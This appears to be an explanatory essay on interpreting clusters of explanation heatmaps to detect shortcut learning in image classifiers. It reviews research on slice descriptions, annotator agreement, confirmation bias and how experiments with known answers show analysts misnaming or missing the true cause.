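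Brain scans allow a better remedy because, unlike horse photographs, they have a standard anatomical template. In *Identifying Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Strategies of Convolutional Neural Network Classifiers* (2025), the researchers warped every heatmap to a standard brain template before clustering, so that the same cell covered roughly the same part of the brain in each one.

The horse clusters have received two different descriptions. Lapuschkin and colleagues distinguished the two source-tag groups by picture format. The ViRelAy guide instead reports that each outlying group has its own copyright notice. Both descriptions may be true, since the wording of the notice could vary with picture format. But the first implies that the classifier learned one cue that appears in two places, while the second implies that it learned several cues.

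The plotting method can also split a group. When Delzer and Bender used UMAP, the largest group often broke into several pieces, which they warn could mislead anyone who does not know how many strategies to expect. A cause that varies by degree may not form a distinct cluster. In one of their datasets, every photograph of a face had a watermark, and the model used the watermark's opacity as a shortcut. In one version, 10 of the 500 non-smiling faces had a bold watermark. Their best attempt to find these produced a group of 30 faces, only six of which had a bold watermark. They had expected better, because a watermark was the showcase example for SpRAy. They suggest that the continuous range of opacity, the small size of the mark and the tiny number of bold examples all contributed to the poor result.

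One cluster can contain several causes. If some images have a copyright notice in the lower left corner and others have a date stamp there, their explanation maps will look much the same. An analyst who opens five images and sees five notices may attribute the whole cluster to notices.

The most visible cluster may also concern something other than the main shortcut. Delzer and Bender trained a model to detect breast cancer that had spread, using microscope images of tissue. The images' colour cast, pink or purple depending on the hospital, predicted cancer, but SpRAy grouped the images by a black bar that covered part of a few of them and happened to occur in only one class. In photographs of blond and non-blond people, the intended shortcut was gender, but the groups often followed the background colour. The bar and the background may have been real additional shortcuts, but the researchers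 did not pursue them. An analyst who reported only the black bar would have missed the colour cast.

### What forty images can and cannot decide

Even when a cluster has a single cause, its members usually share several features that could be that cause. In an invented example, a class contains 300 horse pictures, 40 of which form a cluster. The analyst counts how many pictures inside and outside the cluster have each of three features.

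| Feature | In the cluster (40 images) | In the rest of the class (260 images) | Share of all images with the feature that fall in the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source tag | 36 | 24 | 60% |
| Portrait format | 34 | 78 | 30% |
| Taken by one photographer | 33 | 7 | 83% |

The tag is the most common feature in the cluster, and an analyst who looked only at the 40 images would probably name it as the cause. The photographer is the most distinctive feature, because 33 of that person's 40 pictures are in the cluster. A classifier cannot respond to a photographer's name unless it appears in the image, but it can respond to a habitual lens, backdrop or kind of lighting. The portrait format might also matter, because squeezing a tall picture into a square grid changes the position of everything in it. The classifier might respond to the tag only in portrait pictures, or to the tag in some images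 and the backdrop in others.

The analyst cannot settle this from the counts, because the features overlap too much. At least 23 of the 40 images (36 + 34 + 33 − 80) must have all three. To separate the effect of the tag from that of the photographer, the analyst needs images with one and not the other. The cluster contains at most 11 of these: up to seven tagged pictures by other people and up to four untagged ones by this photographer.

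The cluster does show that the maps are alike under the chosen settings, and roughly where in the image the scores are concentrated. It can also provide evidence against a proposed cause. If only three of the 40 pictures contained a hurdle, hurdles could not explain the group. The four untagged images are useful too, because anyone who names the tag as the cause has to explain why they are in the cluster. They may be clustering errors, or may contain the real cause without the tag.

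The other 260 images can help the analyst narrow the choice further. If the photographer's seven remaining pictures have the same lighting but no tag and no bright corner, the lighting becomes a less likely cause. If the 24 tagged pictures outside the cluster have bright tags in a different place, the tag becomes more likely. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* points out that naturally occurring shortcuts almost always appear alongside genuine features of the class, so real datasets may offer few such comparisons. Inspecting the images cannot show what the classifier would do with a combination that never occurs in the data.

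Lapuschkin and colleagues met this problem with hurdles in pictures of horses. Both the Fisher vector classifier and the neural network seemed to find more of the horses in pictures with hurdles, which suggested that both used the hurdles. But these pictures often show a horse from the front in mid-jump, so its unusually tall, narrow outline could also explain the result. The heatmaps could separate the two explanations because a hurdle and a horse occupy different parts of the picture. The network's scores lay on the horse and the rider's knees, whereas the Fisher vector classifier's lay on the hurdle.

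### A heatmap shows where, not what

When two possible causes occupy the same pixels, a heatmap does not show which one the model used. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) illustrates this with a model that identifies bird species. The heatmaps are almost identical across species because they usually highlight the head or upper body. They do not show whether the model used the colour of the plumage, its texture, the shape of a body part or the position of one part relative to another. If the analyst clustered these maps, birds recognised by colour and birds recognised by shape could easily end up in the same group.

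The colour cast in the cancer images covers all of the tissue, so a bright patch on the tissue is equally consistent with a sound model and a flawed one. Blur is just as hard to locate, because a blurred object can fill the same area as a sharp one.

Negative scores are also ambiguous. In one boat picture, the Fisher vector classifier gave a strongly negative score to a person standing in front of the water. By Lapuschkin and colleagues' account, the score is negative because the person hides the water. An analyst might instead infer that the classifier counts people as evidence against boats, even though people and boats often appear together in the data.

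Concept relevance propagation, introduced in the bird paper, sends relevance back through only one or a few selected channels of the network and makes a separate heatmap for each. Each channel responds to a particular pattern. The analyst can also look at sample images that represent a channel, and may see that one responds to red plumage and another to a curved beak. This narrows the possible interpretations, but a person still has to name what the samples have in common.

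Clustering the scores at a deeper layer can also separate features that overlap in the image, but Delzer and Bender explain that people cannot read those scores as heatmaps. The analyst gets a cleaner group but has less evidence for naming its cause. Delzer and Bender also found that readable heatmaps did not always produce good clusters and that poor-looking ones sometimes produced very good clusters. An analyst who chooses settings to make the heatmaps easy to read may therefore end up with worse groups.

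### Reading averages when single inputs are too large

Brain scans are harder to inspect than the images in these examples because they are three-dimensional. A heatmap for a scan assigns a score to every voxel, the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel. In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) cropped their scans to 160 by 240 by 256 voxels, so each map had about 9.8 million scores. They had 990 scans from people with Alzheimer's disease and 990 from people without it. They inspected single maps, but they also averaged the maps for each model and displayed only the highest-scoring voxels, which together held 40 per cent of the total score.

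The researchers wanted to know how skull-stripping, a routine step that removes everything except the brain from the scan, affects what a model learns. In the average maps, the scores were concentrated at the edge of the brain. This location fits at least two causes. The model might be using the contrast between grey and white matter near the surface, which could reflect the disease, or it might be using the sharp outline left by skull-stripping.

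The researchers therefore turned every voxel either black or white, which removed the texture of the tissue but kept much of the shape, and trained new models on the result. Models trained on ordinary skull-stripped scans averaged 81.6 per cent accuracy. Those trained on black-and-white versions, made at three different thresholds, averaged 78.1, 79.6 and 81.6 per cent. Without skull-stripping, accuracy on ordinary scans was 71.1 per cent. The researchers concluded that the models relied mainly on volume and outline, and little on texture.

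The experiment shows that a model can reach about the same accuracy from shape alone. It is weaker evidence about the original model, which might have used some of the texture available to it. The heatmaps do not rule this out. For the original and black-and-white skull-stripped models, the brightest regions overlapped by only 24 to 31 per cent of their combined area, although the overlap was 10 per cent or less for models trained without skull-stripping.

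Tinauer and colleagues also clustered the heatmaps and averaged each group. Of the three models they compared most closely, only the one that used black-and-white scans without skull-stripping had groups that matched the division between patients and controls. They suggest that heavier preprocessing may have biased the others. A simpler possibility is that a model that relies on the brain's outline may place its scores along the same edge whether or not the brain has shrunk. Its maps then need not separate patients from controls, even when its predictions do.

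In the model whose groups did match, one group's average map had bright areas in the skull, which the researchers call an unexpected strategy for recognising Alzheimer's disease. An average cannot show how many scans the model used that strategy on. If half the maps in a group have a score of 10 in the skull and 0 in the brain, and the other half have the reverse, the average is 5 in both places, the same as if every map had 5 in both. Lapuschkin and colleagues give a similar example with ships, where a network may use the wheelhouse, the sails or the bow, but the brightest part of the average map is the centre of the picture. An analyst who has to work from averages should also map how much the scores vary at each voxel and open a few individual scans, including some that look least like the average.

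## How often readers name the right cause, and how often they agree

The closest measurement of how often people name the right cause comes from a related task. Some algorithms search a dataset for slices, which are groups of similar images on which a model makes many errors. The slices are unlabelled, so a person has to describe what the images in each one have in common, as a reader does with an explanation cluster. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, gave this task to 15 computer-science students and checked their descriptions against other images.

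### Describing slices of errors

The model was a network that recognises objects in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The slices covered five objects (aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli), and an error meant that the model had missed an object in the photo. Two algorithms produced slices. DOMINO compares images using CLIP, a separate model that places pictures and text in a shared embedding. PlaneSpot uses the audited model's last hidden layer and its confidence. The researchers also drew slices at random from the model's errors for comparison.

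Each student saw 12 slices, four from each source, without knowing any slice's source. The screen showed up to 20 images per slice, with red borders around the errors. The student wrote one description that fitted as many images as possible, selected the images it fitted, and rated how hard the slice was to describe. This produced 180 descriptions, three for each of 60 slices.

Johnson and colleagues judged each description by its performance gap:

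gap = (accuracy on the whole class) − (accuracy on images that fit the description)

A description counted as correct if the model's success rate on the group described was more than 20 percentage points below its rate on the whole class. For example, if a model finds 80 per cent of all giraffes but only 55 per cent of giraffes standing with zebras, the gap is 25 points, so "giraffes with zebras" is correct.

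To find new images for this test, the researchers used CLIP to rank the pictures of a class by similarity to the description. They looked through the top 80 and kept up to 40 that matched the description, without knowing which algorithm had produced the slice or how well the model had done on those pictures. For 44 descriptions they found fewer than 15 suitable images, so they tested only the other 136.

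| Source of the slice | Correct descriptions | Displayed images that fitted, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 of 20 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 of 20 |
| DOMINO | 73% | 12.9 of 20 |

Overall, 51 per cent of the descriptions were correct. Only the difference between DOMINO and random errors was statistically significant. The 35 per cent for random errors is a useful baseline because it is how often someone finds a real weakness by looking through unsorted mistakes and writing down whatever recurs.

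The percentages depend heavily on how the researchers estimated accuracy. They measured accuracy on broccoli using the 100 images that CLIP rated most similar to "a photo of broccoli". They reasoned that CLIP favours clear views, and would also favour them among images fitting a description. The model found the broccoli in 88 per cent of those 100 images, but in only 58 per cent of all broccoli images. If the model was 60 per cent accurate on a description, the gap would be 28 points by the first figure and −2 by the second. When the researchers used the whole class, the share of correct descriptions fell to 37 per cent. It rose to 68 per cent with a third method, which looked for images that fitted the description better than the bare class name. DOMINO came first and random errors last with all three methods, so the ranking is more reliable than the figure of 51 per cent.

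The sample was also small, and the 136 descriptions are not independent observations because they came from only 15 people. The students had some training in machine learning but no special knowledge of the subject matter, which they did not need for images of giraffes but would need for images of ovarian follicles. Leaving out descriptions with few matching images also removed rare groups from the results. *HiBug2* (2025), which introduces a later slice-discovery method, reports finding no standard evaluation procedure in this field.

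An analyst can't use 51 per cent as an estimate for explanation clusters, because slices group errors, while a cluster that shows Clever Hans behaviour may consist mostly of right answers. Horse pictures with a source tag would probably have a negative performance gap, since the tag helped the Fisher vector classifier get them right. A slice description can also be correct without naming a cause. For example, a model may do badly on "broccoli on pizza" because cheese hides the broccoli or because the pieces are small. To test a stated cause, an analyst has to intervene by changing the suspected feature and measuring the effect on the output.

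A fixed threshold also works poorly for causes that vary by degree, such as the opacity of a watermark. *GH-ESD* (2025) describes an alternative that would suit these better. It scores each object from 0 to 1 for how fully it fits a description, and looks for errors that increase steadily with the score.

### Why a description that fits can still be wrong

Johnson and colleagues found no evidence that descriptions were more likely to be correct if they fitted more of the displayed images. Among the slices from DOMINO and PlaneSpot, the rank correlation between the number of images that fitted a description and the size of its performance gap was 0.08, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings. Of the descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images, 60 per cent were correct, compared with 61 per cent of all descriptions of algorithm-made slices. With roughly 85 descriptions,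 the researchers could have missed a weak relationship, but probably not a strong one.

They say this happens because the algorithms look for errors, so a slice can contain an unrepresentative sample of the group it seems to depict. Suppose a model finds 70 per cent of all giraffes. An algorithm returns a slice of 20 pictures of giraffes behind fences, and the model got only 7 of them right, or 35 per cent, an apparent gap of 35 points. The analyst then collects 40 other pictures of giraffes behind fences. The model gets 26 of these right, or 65 per cent, which reduces the gap to 5 points.

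The description "giraffes behind fences" fitted every picture in the slice, but it was wrong about the model. If the dataset has 400 such pictures and the model gets 65 per cent of them right, it gets 140 wrong. The algorithm can fill most of a slice with only 13 of those.

Accuracy estimates are rough when they rest on few fresh images. With 40 images and an accuracy of 65 per cent, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 15 points. With 15 images, the minimum in the experiment, it is about 24 points, which is more than the 20-point threshold. Some descriptions near the threshold may therefore have been placed on the wrong side of it.

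*What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) describes a tool that avoids the selection effect by starting from a description and trying to collect every example that fits. But many evaluations still give uniform groups higher scores. *CB-SLICE* (2026), for example, favours small slices drawn from a single known error group over slices that gather the whole group. Small, pure slices are easier to name and act on, but they may misrepresent the larger group the name covers.

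The same problem affects descriptions of single neurons. Researchers usually show people the images that activate a neuron most strongly and ask whether a description fits them. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* that this measures only recall, the share of strongly activating images that the description covers. It doesn't show whether other images that fit the description also activate the neuron. For example, the description "dog" would pass the test for a neuron that responds only to poodles.

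SpRAy selects images by the similarity of their heatmaps, not by error, but it also shows the analyst a selected group. This is another reason to check the horse pictures that have the source tag but fall outside a source-tag cluster.

### Recognising a group without knowing its limits

A name can be accurate and still too broad to predict what the model will do. In *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning*, Laina, Fong and Vedaldi (2020) tested how well people could learn image clusters that came from networks trained without labels. Participants saw ten pictures from a cluster and chose which of two new pictures belonged to it. Guessing would have been right 50 per cent of the time. Participants were right 72 to 100 per cent of the time when the wrong picture was a random one, depending on how closely the clusters matched ordinary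 categories, but only 55 to 75 per cent of the time when the wrong picture came from the most similar cluster.

The participants recognised the subject of a cluster but not what distinguished it from other clusters on the same subject. There were 3,000 clusters for images with 1,000 labels, so many subjects were split across clusters. Two clusters contained snow leopards, one mostly in portrait and the other in full view. Someone who opened only the first would probably write "snow leopard", which describes both. An analyst should therefore look at the neighbouring clusters before naming one.

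Participants sometimes did better with a written description than with examples. For the most mixed clusters from one of the two networks, they chose correctly 84 per cent of the time when given a description and 72 per cent when given the ten pictures. Some clusters consisted of blurry or grainy images with no common subject, and participants knew what to look for when they read the phrase "low quality photo".

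Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, asked 16 people to name features and then use those names to predict how strongly each feature would respond to other images. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks up another model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Most participants correctly identified two such features, "branches" and "water", from the images that activated them most strongly. The correlation between predicted and true values averaged 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water, with large differences between participants. Seven of the 16 recognised all or nearly all of the images that didn't activate the feature, and these participants had written more detailed descriptions. Two features are too few for a general estimate, but the experiment suggests that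 analysts should write "bare branches against the sky" if that is what they mean, and not just "branches".

### Experiments in which the answer is known

Two4Two (Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt, 2021) is software that lets researchers build misleading features into a dataset and then test whether people find them. It draws two types of abstract animal made of blocks. Peaky has a pair of limbs that point inwards, while Stretchy's point outwards. Researchers control the colour, background, block shape and pose, and can make any of these predict the type of animal.

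In the first study, 30 participants looked at images sorted by the model's output and judged statements about what the model used. Of these, 83 per cent recognised that the model used the position of the limbs, but only 43 per cent found the colour bias and 47 per cent the rotation bias. Most correctly rejected the irrelevant features.

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) reported a larger experiment in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* and analysed answers from 192 of 240 participants. They first measured each attribute's influence by changing it alone. Changing the position of the limbs (called "legs" in the paper) reversed the model's prediction in 42 per cent of cases, changing the colour in 7 per cent, and changing the background in 3 per cent. The researchers counted the background as irrelevant because its effect had no consistent direction.

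Each participant saw one of three kinds of material and judged five attributes as relevant or irrelevant. One group saw a grid of images sorted by the model's output. Another saw counterfactuals, images that software gradually alters to shift the model's output from one animal to the other. The third saw automatically discovered "concepts", each a row of five example images with the relevant region highlighted.

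| Material | Correct on all five attributes, on average | Correct on colour | Correct on background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image grid | 81% | 59% | 96% |
| Counterfactuals | 85% | 82% | 79% |
| Concepts | 32% | 32% | 19% |

Participants did about as well overall with the plain grid as with the counterfactuals. The counterfactuals made the colour bias easier to see, but they also changed the background slightly, and some participants took this as a sign that the background mattered.

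Some participants expected every image to support a hypothesis, and most of them missed the colour bias. One saw blue animals of both types and concluded that colour was irrelevant, although blue only made Peaky more likely. An analyst could make the same mistake with a cluster by rejecting a cause because a few images lack the feature.

The concept rows, which most resemble explanation clusters with their heatmaps, produced the worst results. The highlighted region often covered the whole animal, so participants couldn't tell whether its colour, shape or limbs mattered. These concepts also correlated only weakly with the model's output (0.21 to 0.34), so more strongly correlated ones might have done less harm. But the task was easier than an audit in one way, because participants chose from a list of five attributes, whereas an analyst has to think of the feature unprompted.

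### How often readers agree

Johnson and colleagues also compared the descriptions that three students wrote for each slice. Of the 40 slices from DOMINO and PlaneSpot, 25 per cent received three equivalent descriptions. For example, all three students wrote that the model did badly on broccoli on pizza. Two students agreed and the third differed on 45 per cent of the slices, and all three differed on the other 30 per cent.

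Two annotators judged descriptions equivalent if they would pick out the same images. "Children eating broccoli" and "broccoli and small children" were different, since a child can stand next to broccoli without eating it. The annotators compared every pair of descriptions for each slice, 120 pairs in total. Both called 26 pairs equivalent, both called 72 different, and they disagreed about 22. The researchers counted the disputed pairs as equivalent, which brought the total to 48, or 40 per cent. If they had required both annotators to agree, the figure would have been 22 per cent.

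The annotators gave the same verdict on 98 of the 120 pairs, or 82 per cent. This sounds better than it is, because both said "different" most of the time and would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each annotator's verdicts were shuffled at random among the pairs. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If the 22 disputed pairs split evenly, each annotator called 37 pairs equivalent and 83 different. The expected agreement is then (37/120)² + (83/120)², or 0.573, and kappa is (0.817 − 0.573) / (1 − 0.573), or 0.57. Any other split gives a kappa of at most 0.59.

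In *From Input to Output* (2026), two annotators gave each of 40 learned features one of three labels and agreed on 70 per cent of them. Their raw agreement was 12 points lower than in Johnson and colleagues' comparison, but their kappa was almost the same, at 0.576, because less agreement was expected by chance (only about 29 per cent). Krippendorff's alpha, another common measure, also corrects for chance agreement and, as *Topic Modelling* (2024) explains, works for any number of annotators and categories.

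None of these statistics measures accuracy, because readers who make the same mistake also agree. In the Two4Two experiment, 48 of the 59 participants who saw concepts wrongly judged the background relevant. Two of these participants picked at random would both be wrong about the background 66 per cent of the time and both be right 3 per cent of the time, so they would agree 69 per cent of the time. A majority vote would also have given the wrong answer. Readers of an explanation cluster can share a mistake in the same way, because they all see the same selected images and heatmaps.

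An audit should report agreement and accuracy separately. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) does this in a study of film reviews. It reports agreement between annotators on how to interpret the discovered concepts, with a kappa of 0.59 for ordinary clusters and 0.864 for the paper's own method. It also reports how often the annotators' predictions matched the model's output.

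### When disagreement is useful

Some disagreement is noise. Sixt and colleagues excluded 48 participants whose written answers looked copied or showed they had badly misunderstood the task. Deciding whom to exclude also took judgement, and the two annotators who read the answers agreed with a kappa of 0.64. Two readers can also seem to disagree when they mean the same thing but word it differently.

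Disagreement can also show that a cluster is mixed. In *ProxAnn*, Hoyle, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2025) asked people to read keywords and seven documents from a text cluster, write a label for it, and rate how well seven other documents fitted their label. For clusters built from known categories of Wikipedia articles, agreement between the ratings (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.80. For clusters found by three algorithms, it ranged from 0.55 to 0.71 on Wikipedia articles and from 0.31 to 0.37 on summaries of bills in the US Congress. The clusters with low agreement tended to be too broad or to contain several themes. Agreement may also have been lower on the bills because legislation is harder for laypeople than Wikipedia articles. An analyst whose colleagues all read a cluster differently should consider splitting it before looking for a single cause.

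In other cases, the group shares several features, and each reader has noticed a different one. *Human-interpretable clustering of short-text using large language models* (2024) cites research showing that people tend to sort complicated data along a single dimension, which depends on their experience and biases. The paper treats this as a problem for measuring clustering quality. It can help in an audit, because several readers may suggest causes that one reader would miss.

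Extending Hoyle and colleagues' method, in which participants applied only their own labels to new documents, could help an analyst tell these cases apart. Working alone, each reader could describe an explanation cluster, then apply their own description and everyone else's to the same new images. If two descriptions select the same images, they probably differ only in wording. If readers can't apply a description consistently, it is too vague and needs to be rewritten. If two clear descriptions select different images, they name rival causes, like the source tag and the photographer in the invented horse cluster, and the images on which they differ are the most useful to examine.

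## How expectation shapes what the analyst finds

Readers can disagree about a cluster even when none of them is biased. But an analyst who already suspects a copyright notice may look only for images that would support that suspicion, or may read ambiguous images as support. Psychologists call this confirmation bias. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022) quotes the usual definition, by Raymond Nickerson, which covers both seeking and interpreting evidence in ways that favour an existing belief. A report can also be wrong simply because the analyst has no concept of the feature and so cannot name it.

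### Looking only for supporting cases

*On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (Wason, 1960) reports the best-known experiment on how people search for evidence. Wason told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a simple rule, which they had to discover. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Each student wrote down other sets of three numbers, with a reason for each, and Wason told them whether each set followed the rule. He asked them to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident.

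Six students announced the correct rule at the first attempt. Twenty-two announced a wrong one, most often that the numbers go up in twos, and one announced nothing. A student with that idea would try 8, 10, 12 and then 14, 16, 18, and hear "yes" each time, because every set that goes up in twos is also in increasing order. Trying more such sets would never reveal the mistake, but trying 1, 4, 9 would, because it gets a "yes" without going up in twos. Students who were right had tried 8 sets on average before their announcement, compared with 3.7 for those who were wrong.

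Students did not always abandon a rule after hearing that it was wrong. In just over half of cases, the next set still fitted the rejected rule, and three students announced the same rule again in different words. An analyst might similarly change "copyright notice" to "text near the bottom edge" after finding pictures in the cluster that have no notice.

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argued that people can behave this way without wishing to be proved right. People mostly test cases where they expect to find the property they are interested in, which Klayman and Ha call a positive test strategy. This strategy failed in Wason's game because he had designed the game so that the students' guess would be too narrow. If the true rule had been "consecutive even numbers", the guess "goes up in twos" would have been too broad, and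 only a positive test, such as 1, 3, 5, could have exposed the error.

Positive tests are also an efficient way to find exceptions when the suspected feature is rare. Suppose that a cluster contains n of N images, that n images have the feature, and that e images in each group are missing from the other. A random image with the feature lies outside the cluster with probability e/n, and a random image without it lies inside with probability e/(N − n). With 1,000 images, n = 50 and e = 10, the chances of finding an exception are 20 per cent and about 1 per cent, respectively.

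The share of exceptions an analyst finds depends on where they look for positive cases. In the invented horse class, 36 of the 40 pictures in the cluster had a source tag, and so did 24 pictures outside it. An analyst who opens the cluster and looks for tags finds 4 exceptions in 40 pictures, or 10 per cent. One who collects all the tagged pictures and checks whether they belong to the cluster finds 24 exceptions in 60, or 40 per cent. ViRelAy makes it easy to open the pictures in a cluster, but someone has to find the tagged pictures outside it by hand.

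Checking pictures that have the suspected feature is not a bias in itself. Klayman and Ha describe a version of Wason's game, by Tweney and colleagues, in which sets that followed the rule were called DAX and all others MED. Players treated DAX and MED as two rules to discover and tested each with positive cases. They ran even fewer negative tests than usual but succeeded much more often.

### Reading ambiguous evidence as support

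The most direct evidence that belief changes how people read charts comes from scatterplots. Xiong, Stokes and colleagues (2022), in *Seeing What You Believe or Believing What You See?*, asked people to estimate the correlation in four plots with true correlations of 0.4 or 0.6 and axes labelled only X and Y. After an unrelated task, participants saw the same plots with real labels, such as environmental regulations and air quality. They overestimated the correlation by about 0.1 when they believed the two things were strongly related, and underestimated it by about as much when they believed them unrelated. A control experiment that used new letters instead of real labels ruled out repetition as the explanation.

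This is confirmation bias in the strict sense, because people judged the same data twice and their errors followed their beliefs. Xiong and colleagues do not establish whether belief changed what people saw or only what they reported. An error of 0.1 would seldom reverse an analyst's reading of a clear heatmap, but it could decide a borderline case, such as whether a patch in the corner is bright enough to count.

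They also describe an earlier study in which participants heard a story about some of the values in a chart and then had to ignore it. Participants still found those values more noticeable, and they expected people who had not heard the story to notice them too. An analyst who knows about a shortcut may also overestimate how obvious it is to a colleague.

Specialists can also favour explanations that match their expectations. Before running the study in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024), the researchers inspected heatmaps over text, some of them made with a variant of LRP, and noticed that they judged a map good when it marked the words they would have marked themselves. This is a poor standard, because a model may rely on words that no person would choose. The observation is only an anecdote, but SpRAy clusters the same kind of map. The same preference can distort tests of explanation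 methods. *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (2021) points out that people find it easier to predict a model's output when the model behaves as they expect, so an explanation may seem to have helped with a correct guess when it contributed little.

Researchers sometimes use the term "confirmation bias" too broadly. In *HIVE* (2021), people who saw an image classifier's prediction with a visual explanation tended to believe the prediction, even when it was wrong. The paper calls this confirmation bias, but over-trust seems a better description. The researchers had omitted the class names so that participants could not draw on prior knowledge, which left them little to confirm.

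A picture can also make a claim more believable to someone who doubts it at first. Law, Lo and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Perception in Question-Answering Systems*, showed 200 people a computer system's answers to questions such as why Mississippi has a high poverty rate. Each answer named a cause, and some were unreasonable, such as the claim that low obesity leads to high house prices. A quarter of the participants saw only the claims. The rest also saw a scatterplot of the two quantities, in some cases with additional text.

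Participants rated each claim from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree). On average, they disagreed with the unreasonable claims, but less strongly with a scatterplot (−0.47) than without one (−1.44). For claims that were hard to judge, average agreement was 0.87 with a scatterplot and 0.04 without one.

This result does not show confirmation bias, because the experiment did not test whether people favoured what they already believed. Some of the shift may be reasonable, since a scatterplot is evidence of a correlation. But it cannot show what causes what, just as a plot of explanation clusters can show that some heatmaps are alike without showing why. Warning people that correlation is not causation lowered their agreement with the reasonable claims, from 2.13 to 1.65, but had no significant effect on their agreement with the unreasonable ones, so it did not make them more discerning.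 In a second experiment, where all the claims were reasonable, Law and colleagues found no such effects.

### When more explanations reinforce a misreading

An analyst who has misread one explanation might be expected to correct the mistake after seeing others. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, examined this in interviews with nine people who had no training in machine learning. The model scored applications for a higher credit-card limit, and participants saw three explanations of one applicant's score:

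- a feature-importance chart, which showed how much each feature had raised or lowered the score;
- a counterfactual explanation, which listed the smallest changes that would lead to a different score;
- individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, which showed how the score would change as one feature varied.

Participants could not answer all of the researchers' questions from any single explanation, but they rarely noticed when the information they wanted was missing. For instance, all nine tried to work out from the shape of the ICE curves which features had mattered most to the current score, although the curves do not show this.

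The researchers then showed the three explanations on one screen. Together, they contained every answer, but participants often stuck to the explanation they found most intuitive. One participant had ranked the features by their ICE curves. The ranking seemed to match the importance chart, and the participant took this as proof that the curves could validly be read that way. Another could not understand the importance chart and ignored it.

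These participants settled on an interpretation and then judged new material by whether it agreed, which is close to confirmation bias in the strict sense. The evidence is thin because it comes from nine laypeople talking through their reasoning. But an analyst using ViRelAy faces a similar temptation, because its heatmaps and clusters are not independent and will often agree even when the analyst has misread both.

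Xuan and colleagues followed the interviews with an online experiment on 316 people. They tested a chatbot, the Explanation Navigator, that detects when a user's question goes beyond the explanation on the screen. It then tells the user why and supplies another explanation that can answer the question. Participants practised with the chatbot, then answered ten questions about new applicants without it. For six of them, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table gives the share of those six questions that participants got right.

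| What participants practised with | Feature-importance chart | ICE curves |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation alone | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| A chatbot that only pointed out the explanation's limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| The full Explanation Navigator | 65.7% | 60.6% |

After practice with the chatbot, people's accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 67.6 to 80.4 per cent for the importance chart. It should have fallen if practice had only taught them to answer "cannot tell" more often. The low scores in the top row show that people lacked knowledge of what each kind of explanation can support. The experiment did not measure whether people favoured evidence for an earlier belief, so its larger sample does not strengthen the finding from the interviews.

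Expectations can also do harm when an explanation contradicts them. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment with counsellors at a public employment service, who used a model to judge which jobseekers risked long-term unemployment. The counsellors made worse decisions when the explanation showed a feature about which they held a conflicting belief. Wan and colleagues suggest that the conflict draws attention to that feature and away from other relevant ones. Similarly, an analyst surprised to see a fence highlighted in a heatmap might overlook the rest of the heatmap.

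### Missing a shortcut that nobody has mentioned

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether people can find a shortcut without knowing what to look for. Their 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some classifiers were sound, and others relied on a shortcut the researchers had planted. They told one randomly chosen group about possible shortcuts and did not mention them to the other.

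The experiment compared three types of explanation with a control condition in which participants saw only the model's predictions. The first was a heatmap made with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over many noisy copies of an image. The second was concept activation, which measures how sensitive the model's score for a class is to a concept the user defines with example images. The third was a ranking of the training images that most influenced a prediction. The table gives the median ratings.

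| Material | Sound model, uninformed | Sound model, informed | Shortcut model, uninformed | Shortcut model, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-image ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Uninformed participants rated the shortcut model 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the explanations. The explanations therefore lowered their confidence somewhat, but only to the middle of the scale, which is hardly a rejection. Among informed participants, only those who used concept activation rejected the model, giving it a median rating of 2.

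The ratings of the sound model cast doubt even on that success. With concept activation, information about shortcuts lowered the sound model's median rating by one point as well, from 4 to 3. Informed participants may have become more suspicious without getting better at telling the two models apart. With predictions alone, they rated the shortcut model above the sound one. However, medians on a five-point scale are coarse and can hide differences between groups.

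The uninformed participants had no particular shortcut in mind, so their ratings show missing knowledge rather than confirmation bias. Concept activation may have helped informed participants because it scores a named concept, so they didn't have to recognise the feature in a heatmap. But someone first has to think of the concept and collect examples of it.

People who are busy with a specific question can also overlook something they would otherwise easily recognise. Yanai and Lercher, in *A hypothesis is a liability*, gave students made-up data on the body mass index and daily steps of 1,786 people. One group had three hypotheses to test, while the other only had to say what it concluded from the data. Plotting the two quantities against each other produced a picture of a gorilla. Students without hypotheses were almost five times more likely to see it.

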